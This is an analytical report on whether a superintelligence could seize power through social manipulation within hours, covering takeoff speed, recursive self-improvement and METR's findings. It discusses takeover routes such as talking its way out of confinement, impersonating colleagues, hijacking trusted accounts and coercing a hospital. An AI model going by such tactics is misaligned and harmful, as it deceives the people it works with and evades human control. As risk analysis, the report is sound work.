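# Could a newly created superintelligence gain power through social manipulation within hours?

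## The claim and its five premises

Some writers on AI risk hold that a machine far more capable than any human could appear suddenly and then gain control of human affairs, mainly by influencing people, before anyone could respond. Concretely, the claim is roughly that an AI company leaves a system running overnight, and by morning the system is far more intelligent than the people who built it. It talks to the engineers on shift, then to people outside the company, by text and by voice, perhaps under false names. By midday people are carrying out its plan. Some think they are doing their ordinary jobs, others think they are helping a friend or making easy money, and nobody who understands the whole plan can still stop it.

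The timescale matters because most of the ways people deal with a dangerous technology take longer than hours. Engineers need time to find and fix faults, journalists to report on them, courts to hear cases, and parliaments to pass laws. If a machine could go from ordinary software to actually holding power within hours, only the precautions already in place when it started would help. A ten-year takeover would look more like other problems that societies have had to manage, with mixed success.

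### What the words mean

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. Bostrom counts social skill as a kind of thinking, which makes every superintelligence good with people by definition. Someone arguing for the claim can therefore assume skill at manipulation without showing that a real machine would become brilliant at programming and at handling people at the same time.

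Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard (or fast) takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which is too short for society to adapt. A soft (or slow) takeoff lasts years or longer, and weaker systems change the world first.

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, honestly or dishonestly. Social manipulation is narrower. It means getting people to serve one's ends by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. Bostrom uses "social manipulation" more broadly, for all skill at influencing people, and includes it in a list of "cognitive superpowers". For the claim to hold, superhuman persuasion has to mean skill clearly above that of the best human persuaders across several kinds of task, not just in short chat arguments.

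Power ordinarily means the ability to get one's way even when others object. The claim is about power that people cannot take back once they realise what has happened, which excludes the temporary power a swindler has over a victim. In its most extreme version, the claim is about what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

### Where the hours came from

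The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives an order of events but no timescale, although the word "explosion" suggests speed. It is as consistent with a process that takes forty years as with one that takes a night.

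The short timescale came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and remarked that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge expected the runaway to go faster than any earlier technical revolution, and asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began. In a bracketed remark, he credited the timescale of hours to the novelist Greg Bear, who "paints a picture of the major changes happening in a matter of hours".

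The story was "Blood Music", which Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, dates to the June 1983 issue of the magazine *Analog*. It is an odd precursor to a claim about AI, because the intelligence in it belongs to engineered living cells that multiply inside a researcher's body, and no computer persuades anyone to do anything. Someone may well have given a timescale of hours before Bear did, but Vinge names nobody earlier.

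The number later became part of a definition. By 1998 Vinge was sorting possible futures into "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" on a futurist mailing list. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length document from the research institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a hard takeoff as a mind passing from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". In a 2005 talk, Vinge gave a figure of "perhaps less than 100 hours" (about four days) and said there would be no obvious warning signs. He thought such an abrupt onset would resemble a natural disaster more than a social or technological change.

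Bostrom's book then supplied the classes that most later writers cite. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises them: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom also expresses the speed as the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. Writers still use the terms differently. *AI takeoff*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, allows a hard takeoff "minutes, days, or months", though Bostrom would class a takeoff of several months as moderate.

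All of these figures are for how fast the machine itself would grow or how soon great changes in general would arrive, and none is for how long it would take to seize control. The closest thing in the early literature is a thought experiment in Vinge's 1993 essay, which is also an early version of the claim about persuasion. Vinge was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could keep a superhuman machine in physical confinement and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

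At a speed ratio of a million to one, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds for the masters, so ten years of planning take just over five minutes, and a single outside hour holds about 114 years. This is why hours can seem like ample time, but the calculation covers only the prisoner's side of the conversation. The masters still have to read the advice, believe it and unlock the door at their own speed.

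### Takeoff time and takeover time

Two different clocks are running here, and a good many disputes about "fast" and "slow" AI mix them up. Takeoff time runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Takeover time runs from the first superintelligence to the moment when it holds power that people cannot take back. In symbols, if human-level AI arrives at time *H*, superintelligence at time *S* and irreversible power at time *P*, then

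takeoff time = *S* − *H*, and takeover time = *P* − *S*.

The definitions don't tie the length of the takeover to the length of the takeoff. Suppose a company's system goes from human level on a Monday evening to superintelligence on Tuesday morning, but it runs on a few closely watched machines, and few people trust it. After this one-night takeoff, the takeover lasts six years, as the system advises ministries and makes itself useful until nobody can switch it off. Now suppose the takeoff instead lasts twelve years, with the company gradually improving the system and selling each version. By the time the system becomes superintelligent, it already routes the electricity, runs the payrolls and plans the army's supplies, so the takeover lasts only a few hours.

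An argument about whether AI will improve gradually or overnight does not by itself show how fast a takeover would be. The scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent overnight and gains power by midday requires both the improvement and the takeover to be fast.

The vocabulary makes this harder than necessary. The LessWrong forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people have talked past each other for years because the words "slow" and "fast" conflate how smoothly AI improves with how soon it arrives. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar complaint in the 1998 mailing-list debate over Vinge's essay, saying that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

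A system could start gaining influence before it is superintelligent, so part of the takeover could happen during the takeoff. In the extreme case, *P* could come before *S*, and the world would lose control to a machine that was not superintelligent. Most versions of the claim ignore this possibility and time the takeover from the moment the system becomes superintelligent, which gives "by midday" a definite starting point.

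### The argument in five steps

Few advocates lay the argument out as a list. Put together from its parts, it needs five premises.

1. AI capability jumps suddenly, from around human level to far beyond it.
2. The resulting system is superhuman at manipulation from the start.
3. It can reach the people who matter, and they respond to it.
4. Their compliance adds up to lasting power.
5. All of this fits into hours.

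The "people who matter" include gatekeepers, meaning anyone who can give or deny the system something it needs, such as an engineer who can open a network connection or a bank officer who can release a payment. Reaching them means getting them to read a message, take it seriously and act on it.

The claim depends on each of its five premises. Without a sudden jump in capability, people encounter weaker manipulators first and have some chance to learn from them. If the superintelligence lacks manipulative skill at the start, it may give itself away while it is still clumsy with people. If it cannot reach anyone, even superb persuasive skill is harmless for as long as the isolation lasts. If people's compliance does not add up to lasting power, the result is a fraud or a short-lived crisis, after which people change the passwords and investigate. If the process takes longer than hours, a takeover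 by persuasion could be just as permanent, but people might see it coming.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so its probability is found by multiplying the probability of each premise, assuming the ones before it are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance on that basis should give the conclusion 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, the result is about 3 percent. Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results would give the wrong answer because the premises support one another. A more persuasive system, for example, needs to reach fewer people and needs less time with each of them. A low probability for this scenario also doesn't imply a low probability of AI takeover in general, because a system might gain power by breaking into computers or by making itself useful over many years, and neither route requires all five premises.

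The argument also depends on the system seeking power. Bostrom argues that control over resources, and over anyone who might interfere, helps with almost any goal, so even a machine that didn't value power for its own sake would have reason to acquire it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun reject this. Pinker thinks it projects the psychology of ambitious men onto intelligence, and LeCun sees no reason why anyone would build drives like self-preservation into a machine. The rest of this report takes the motive as given, because what the system would try to do can be separated from what it could achieve if it tried.

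The parties divide over the five premises quite unevenly:

- **The sudden jump.** Hanson finds it implausible, because a single AI would have to become vastly better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined, and the researcher Paul Christiano, in a long exchange with Yudkowsky, expected explosive growth that would show up in the world economy well before its steepest part.
- **Manipulative skill from the start.** Bostrom holds that a system with expert programming ability could improve itself until it had the other skills too, while doubters answer that influence over people may have a ceiling, or may take practice on real people that no overnight run provides.
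- **Access and response.** Drexler's proposal for confinement amounts to a denial of this premise, and Vinge's prisoner with the helpful advice is the reply.
- **Lasting power.** The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the most damaging people in history gained control of large parts of the world with words and not with physical strength, whereas the futurist Max More stresses that even very fast AIs would go on depending on other people to get things done.
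- **The hours.** More disputes these most directly, on the ground that a superintelligence would have to work through slow human organisations, and expects the old rules to survive the first night and probably the first years; Yudkowsky, at the other extreme, has described a future in which the economy grows at its usual pace right up to the point where everybody falls over dead within seconds.

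## How fast a takeoff could be

Most arguments for the first premise, a sudden jump in capability, rest on Good's sequence of machines that each design a better one, now usually called recursive self-improvement. The speed of this process depends on what happens in each round of design.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has a model that can do some of the company's research. The model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code and runs a small experiment. If the change works, the company can train an equally capable model with less computing power. It uses the computing power it saves to train a more capable model, which is better at research and may find the next useful change sooner.

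*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits this loop into links that are measurable in principle. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability halves. Efficiency and training compute determine how capable the next model is. That capability, along with human researchers and experiments, then determines how quickly efficiency improves. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can weaken the whole loop even if the others are strong.

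Recursive self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. Definitions differ on how much of the work the machines must do. A July note from METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, lists uses of the term that range from any feedback at all, which has been going on for years, to fully autonomous growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says the company has not reached that point.

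### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom calls the effort that goes into improving a system "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". With *C* for capability, *O* for optimization power and *R* for recalcitrance, Bostrom's relation is

d*C*/d*t* = *O* / *R*.

If a fixed team of people does all the work and improvements stay equally hard to find, *O* and *R* are constant, and capability rises by the same amount every month. If the system does the research itself, *O* rises in proportion to *C*. With *R* still constant, capability then grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month.

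A runaway takes more than that. Either the effort has to grow faster than capability, or the resistance has to fall as the system improves. If *O* rises in proportion to *C* while *R* falls in proportion to it, then d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², where *k* is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. (A real machine would hit some physical limit first.)

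Another possibility, which gets less attention, is that the system does all its own research, but improvements become harder to find just as fast as the system gets better at finding them. *O* and *R* then rise in proportion, and growth is steady. So even complete automation of AI research need not cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, who thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

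Bostrom's relation can't settle the matter, because recalcitrance is simply a name for whatever makes improvement slow. Somebody has to measure it.

### Ninety days, then forty-five

Numbers make the runaway case easier to judge. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 90 days, the second 45, the third 22.5, and so on. After ten doublings the system is 1,024 times as capable as at the start (what that would mean in practice is a fair question), and the next doubling will take 90 ÷ 2¹⁰ days, or about two hours. But the ten doublings have together taken

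90 + 45 + 22.5 + … + 0.18 ≈ 179.8 days,

which is nearly six months, and the first doubling alone took half of it.

Whether this counts as a hard takeoff depends on where human level falls on the curve. If the system was at human level on day one, the takeoff lasted up to six months, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. If it reached human level only after the seventh doubling, the takeoff was the last three doublings, which took about 30 hours. That is a hard takeoff by almost any definition, so a smooth curve can contain a takeoff that lasts about a day. In this second case, though, people would have spent more than five months alongside systems that were below human level and improving faster and faster.

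Outsiders might have noticed substantial progress by then. Capability would have doubled by day 90, quadrupled by day 135 and reached eight times its starting level by day 158, with three weeks still to go. A company that released its systems along the way would have put out several visibly better ones at shrinking intervals.

A company that kept its best systems to itself would have shown outsiders much less. The newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a real example. Anthropic's public models alone show one step upwards and an otherwise unchanged pace, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. In the 90-day example, the company's own staff would have had six months' warning, and everyone else might have had a few weeks.

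### The software intelligence explosion

Some of the feedback in AI development is economic. Better AI earns money, which buys more chips for training better AI. That loop can't happen overnight, because people have to make and install the chips. A jump within hours would have to come from better software on existing machines, which is why writers on the subject treat the "software intelligence explosion" as a separate case.

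Its key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is greater than 1, the doubled effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

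Cunningham and colleagues borrow a standard equation for this from the economist Charles Jones. With the simplifying assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much work, the growth rate of efficiency *A* is proportional to

(research effort) × *A*^(−1/*r*).

The last factor stands for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort is itself proportional to *A*, and the first doubling again takes 90 days, the equation gives these results:

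| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 13 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years | 90 days |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 13 months | 9 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10 months | 3 days |
| No diminishing returns | 0.5 times | 6 months | 2 hours |

In the 90-day example in the bottom row, doubling times can keep halving only if ideas never get harder to find, which is a very strong assumption. Economists have found that ideas do get harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors. The assumption can be relaxed a little if AI researchers become cleverer as well as more numerous, since doubling efficiency might then more than double the research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that in some human fields exceptional researchers are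 hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

Estimates of *r* are rough. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, the boundary between fizzling and accelerating, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. Different data would put it on either side of that boundary. The estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year (for the main phase of training at the largest scale) to tenfold (for everything together). If inputs triple each year, those figures give values of *r* of about 0.8 and 2.1.

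The same paper also calculates what the current loop, in which people still do much of the work, would need to sustain itself. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point made research about 15 percent more productive, those 4.5 points would double research effort, which would double efficiency again, and the loop would just sustain itself.

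The actual gain per point seems to have been lower. Anthropic's models rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Even if those 16 points produced all of that gain, it is only about 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated it. On these figures, the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

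They also think the gain per point is rising, and later reports fit that. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold speed-up from their internal models. Over the same 16 points, that would be about 16 percent a point, close to the threshold. But the internal models were newer and presumably scored higher on the index, and research depends on more than the speed of researchers. The 9 percent figure is also a poor guide to a laboratory without human researchers, because it comes from a period when people still did most of the thinking.

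### Chips, training runs and low branches

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models, with the rest going to experiments and other runs. A company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would still have the same chips, so most of the new researchers might have to wait to use them. Alternatively, better researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using a decade of data on four leading AI companies, but the two versions of their economic model gave divergent answers.

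Training also takes time. The final training run of a leading model has usually lasted weeks or months. In the 90-day example, the fourth doubling takes only 11 days, so from about that point the company could no longer train a large new model from scratch within a single doubling. The usual reply is that many improvements don't need a new training run. Developers also get gains from better prompting, giving models tools, and the software they build around a finished model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that such improvements were equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Some of them can take effect the day somebody writes them. But an overnight jump would need improvements like these to take a system from human level to far beyond it without changing the underlying model, and nobody has shown that they could.

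Diminishing returns could also slow a takeoff. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but this is little evidence of how well it will do on the high ones. Some algorithms also have a ceiling. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its theoretical efficiency, no amount of intelligence can more than double its speed.

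Uneven progress causes a related problem. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and an AI makes one step a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other. The total compute needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt," in which progress accelerates, perhaps dramatically, and then stalls when the unimproved step accounts for most of the compute.

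Some research also has to be done in sequence, which further limits the speed of a takeoff. Doubling the number of researchers seldom halves the time, because one experiment often depends on the result of another. In a July 2026 report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argued that this could delay a runaway even after AI has taken over all research. Every figure in the table above leaves this out, so the true times would be longer.

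These limits don't prove that a fast takeoff is impossible. METR's July note reviews most of them, finds overwhelming evidence for none, and concludes that "an extended and rapid acceleration" cannot be ruled out. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up even as each new step takes more work, provided that the capacity for work grows faster than the work each step requires.

### One discovery in one night

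Everything so far treats progress as a long series of small gains. The best argument for a sudden jump is that today's methods may be missing something that a single discovery would supply. Human brains learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do, so better ways of learning evidently exist. An AI researcher might find one and apply it at once in a data centre full of chips that a company had bought to run much less efficient software.

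Cunningham and colleagues generally doubt that a runaway is imminent, but they take seriously the possibility that a system good only at optimising benchmarks might come across an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates the model while it is in use. Such an algorithm would remove the wait for a training run and could quickly turn a narrow skill into a broad one.

Past progress gives some idea of how large such a discovery would have to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 took 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, where "effective" counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The two models came out about four years apart. Making a jump of that size in one night, on the same chips, would need an algorithm at least 100,000 times as efficient as the old one. All the algorithmic progress between 2019 and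 2026 made it about 700 times cheaper to train a model to GPT-2's level, so the discovery would have to provide more than a hundred times the gain that the whole field made in seven years. Someone who believes in the missing insight can answer that it would differ in kind from the field's earlier gains, and past averages can't rule that out.

A more technical objection is that much of the algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues write the extreme case as *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. In that case, better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, and further improvements add nothing until someone installs more chips. If real algorithms behave even partly like this, a major discovery would produce a jump and then a plateau, though the jump could still be large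 enough to matter.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the strength of the loop mostly from what AI companies chose to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest inside look at a company so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

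Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

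METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers go faster. The removals matter most for the question of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic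 removed the analysis behind that finding.

The doubling has persuaded some careful people that major changes are near. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on software and training compute. If growth in compute did not speed up, software progress must have become two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speedup must be the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

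Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. Davidson now expects a much earlier date for AI taking over AI research entirely, but has changed views only moderately on whether progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The doubled pace counts against the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, because research sped up while the growth of compute did not. A milder view, that the shortage of chips will start to slow research later, remains possible. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way", which seems right on the public evidence.

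### From twice as fast to overnight

Doubling the pace of progress falls far short of a jump within hours. At 1.9 times the old rate, ten hours would produce as much progress as 19 hours did before. Fitting a year of progress at the old rate into those ten hours would require a pace nearly 880 times the old one, or almost nine further doublings.

Cotra's reasoning also shows that progress speeds up much less than researchers do, since researchers who work ten times as fast have produced only about twice the progress. If the square rule still held and ideas got no harder to find, software progress at 880 times the old rate would take researchers who worked about 770,000 times as fast, which is not far from the million-to-one advantage that Vinge gave his prisoner. A simple rule is not reliable that far outside the range it was made for, but it does suggest that getting a fast takeoff from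 faster thinking alone, with the same chips, would take an enormous increase in speed.

None of this rules out a very fast ending. In the 90-day example, the pace doubles with every doubling of capability, so the first doubling of the pace looks undramatic, but the ninth comes within hours of the eighth. If METR had begun its assessment eleven weeks before the end of that curve, it would have found a system only about 2.3 times as capable as at the start of the curve, and the runaway would have finished at about the same time as the fieldwork. A doubled pace is consistent with both the early part of an explosion and a growth spurt.

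A second METR result, from later the same month, looks more like ordinary exponential growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. At a steady four months per doubling, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working year of about 2,000 hours would take 11 doublings, or a little over three and a half years, which is very fast compared with most technologies but far from overnight.

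The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasters did not expect even this much acceleration. In August 2025 a METR pilot study by Cunningham and colleagues, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The experts' median chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The question was about the growth of effective compute, which is not quite what METR later measured at Anthropic. Still, a rough doubling at one company within 15 months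 makes both answers look low. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about an acceleration over years, and even Cotra's extrapolation takes months. Anyone who expects the whole takeoff to happen overnight relies on the last, steepest part of a runaway acceleration or on a single great discovery, and so far no measurement supports either.

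It also matters which abilities are speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the world, and they think a runaway in the narrow skills is more likely in the near term. The loop needs only the narrow skills to continue. Computers can check code and mathematics automatically, so models can practise on them millions of times. That is much harder where success is vague or takes a long time to show. There is some sign of this in the November tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company's system could therefore become extremely good at making algorithms faster overnight without getting any better at dealing with people.

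## What social manipulation requires

The second premise is that a system that improved its own algorithms overnight would be far better than any human at social manipulation by morning. How much this requires depends on what counts as manipulation, because there are many ways to get someone to do something, including honest ones.

### Forms of influence

Suppose a system wants an engineer to open a network connection. It might truthfully explain that a repair will fail without one. This is rational persuasion, which uses facts and reasons that still seem good after people have thought them over. It might falsely write that a manager has approved the change, which is deception. It might play on the engineer's guilt about colleagues who will lose their weekend if the repair fails, which most people would call manipulation. It might threaten to publish the engineer's private messages (coercion)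 or offer $2,000 (payment).

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Deception is a special case of manipulation. Coercion differs because it forcibly narrows the person's options.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The phrase "getting round reason" suggests something hidden, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the same difficulty about charm and peer pressure. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, some as pressure short of coercion, and some as either.

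A true but selective argument is a harder case. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her view of abortion. She withholds some facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, because she thinks they are true but would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", provided that Anna believes her own conclusion and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her silence. The same silence would not count if it came from a salesperson or an advocate, because Bob should expect a one-sided case from them.

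By this test, an AI assistant would find it hard to justify being selective, because people usually take it for a neutral adviser. A system that did not believe its own conclusion would fall outside Breakey's definition, but only because it would be misleading people in a more ordinary way. In either case, checking its messages for lies would turn up none. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) also notes that rational persuasion can do harm when people lack important information.

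Offers can be hard to distinguish from threats. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept, but both depend on what the person would otherwise have had. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and promises to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a service. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Kiener also reports the view that an offer can coerce if the person making it is keeping the other from something better. On that view, a system that secretly slowed down a hospital's computers and then offered to speed them up would be coercing the hospital.

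Even a deal that leaves both sides better off can be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives John Locke's example of an anchor that usually sells for £100. The captain of a ship in distress would gladly pay £5,000 for it and still be better off, but Locke thought it unjust to charge that much.

These distinctions matter more for judging the system's conduct than for predicting whether the engineer will open the connection. Bostrom uses "social manipulation" broadly, to include honest persuasion as well as trickery. This makes the second premise easier to satisfy, because a system could make considerable progress without lying.

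### Bostrom's six superpowers

Social manipulation is one of six abilities that Bostrom thinks would matter most to a machine trying to take control of the world.

| Superpower | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments and organisations |
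| Hacking | Steal computing power and money, escape confinement, take over infrastructure |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and other new technology |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and equipment |

*Superintelligence 8*, another set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine that outsold every living salesperson would not qualify on that basis alone. The overnight scenario probably doesn't require that much ability.

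Bostrom expects a system that is strong in one of these areas to be able to acquire the rest. Social skill is a form of information processing, so a machine that is bad with people but good enough at programming AI could eventually build that skill and add it to itself. A machine with only social skill could recruit human programmers to improve it, and one with only strategic skill could arrange to become the system that engineers choose to improve. Bostrom leaves open whether a machine might stay strong in some areas and weak in others for a significant time.

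This argument is fairly convincing about what is eventually possible, but it gives no timescale. Getting from programming to social skill may be slow, because tact is much harder to test automatically than code. For example, to find out whether it has learned to calm a suspicious security officer, a machine would have to try it on a real one or a very good imitation.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, makes a more general criticism. Bostrom infers from the human rise over other animals that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Davis replies that an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no corresponding power over it, and that a superintelligence might stand in the same relation to people. A reader in the same discussion adds that people 20,000 years ago were already intelligent but lacked most of the power that accumulated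 culture has since brought. That point partly supports Bostrom's case, because an AI system trained on text starts with a large share of that culture.

### The parts of the skill

A machine's speed could let it think more than a person can between human replies and hold many conversations at once, but people would not reply any sooner. How much that speed helps therefore depends on what the machine is trying to do.

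Speed helps most with producing arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems out-argued expert human persuaders in short text conversations. Their explanation, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), is that the AI could quickly bring more information to bear. Coached experts could tie with an AI that was restricted to writing at human speed and length. But however fast an AI writes, a person reading about 240 words a minute gets through only about 14,000 words in an hour.

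Working out what someone wants and fears takes both thought and data. If the system has years of someone's messages, it can study them thoroughly before contacting them. It has to ask about anything the messages leave out. In principle, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one possibility among a million. Real answers are less informative because people misremember, dodge the question or don't know what they want, and 20 questions from a stranger may arouse suspicion.

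Impersonation can be quick, at least in writing. A machine posing as an invented stranger needs only a plausible history. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Passing as a target's colleague is harder. The machine can copy the colleague's style from old emails, but it may not know what the two have discussed in person, and the target can expose the impersonation by phoning the real colleague. The machine may have no chance to learn from a failed attempt.

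Trust usually takes longest, because people look for a record of kept promises, and that record takes time to build no matter how much thinking the system does. The system might be able to use existing trust instead. If the engineers have relied on earlier versions of the same assistant for two years, they trust the new one on its first night, whether or not it deserves it. The system could also take over a person's account and use that person's reputation. A newly created system might therefore have a good deal of trust from people who used its predecessors and almost none from anyone else.

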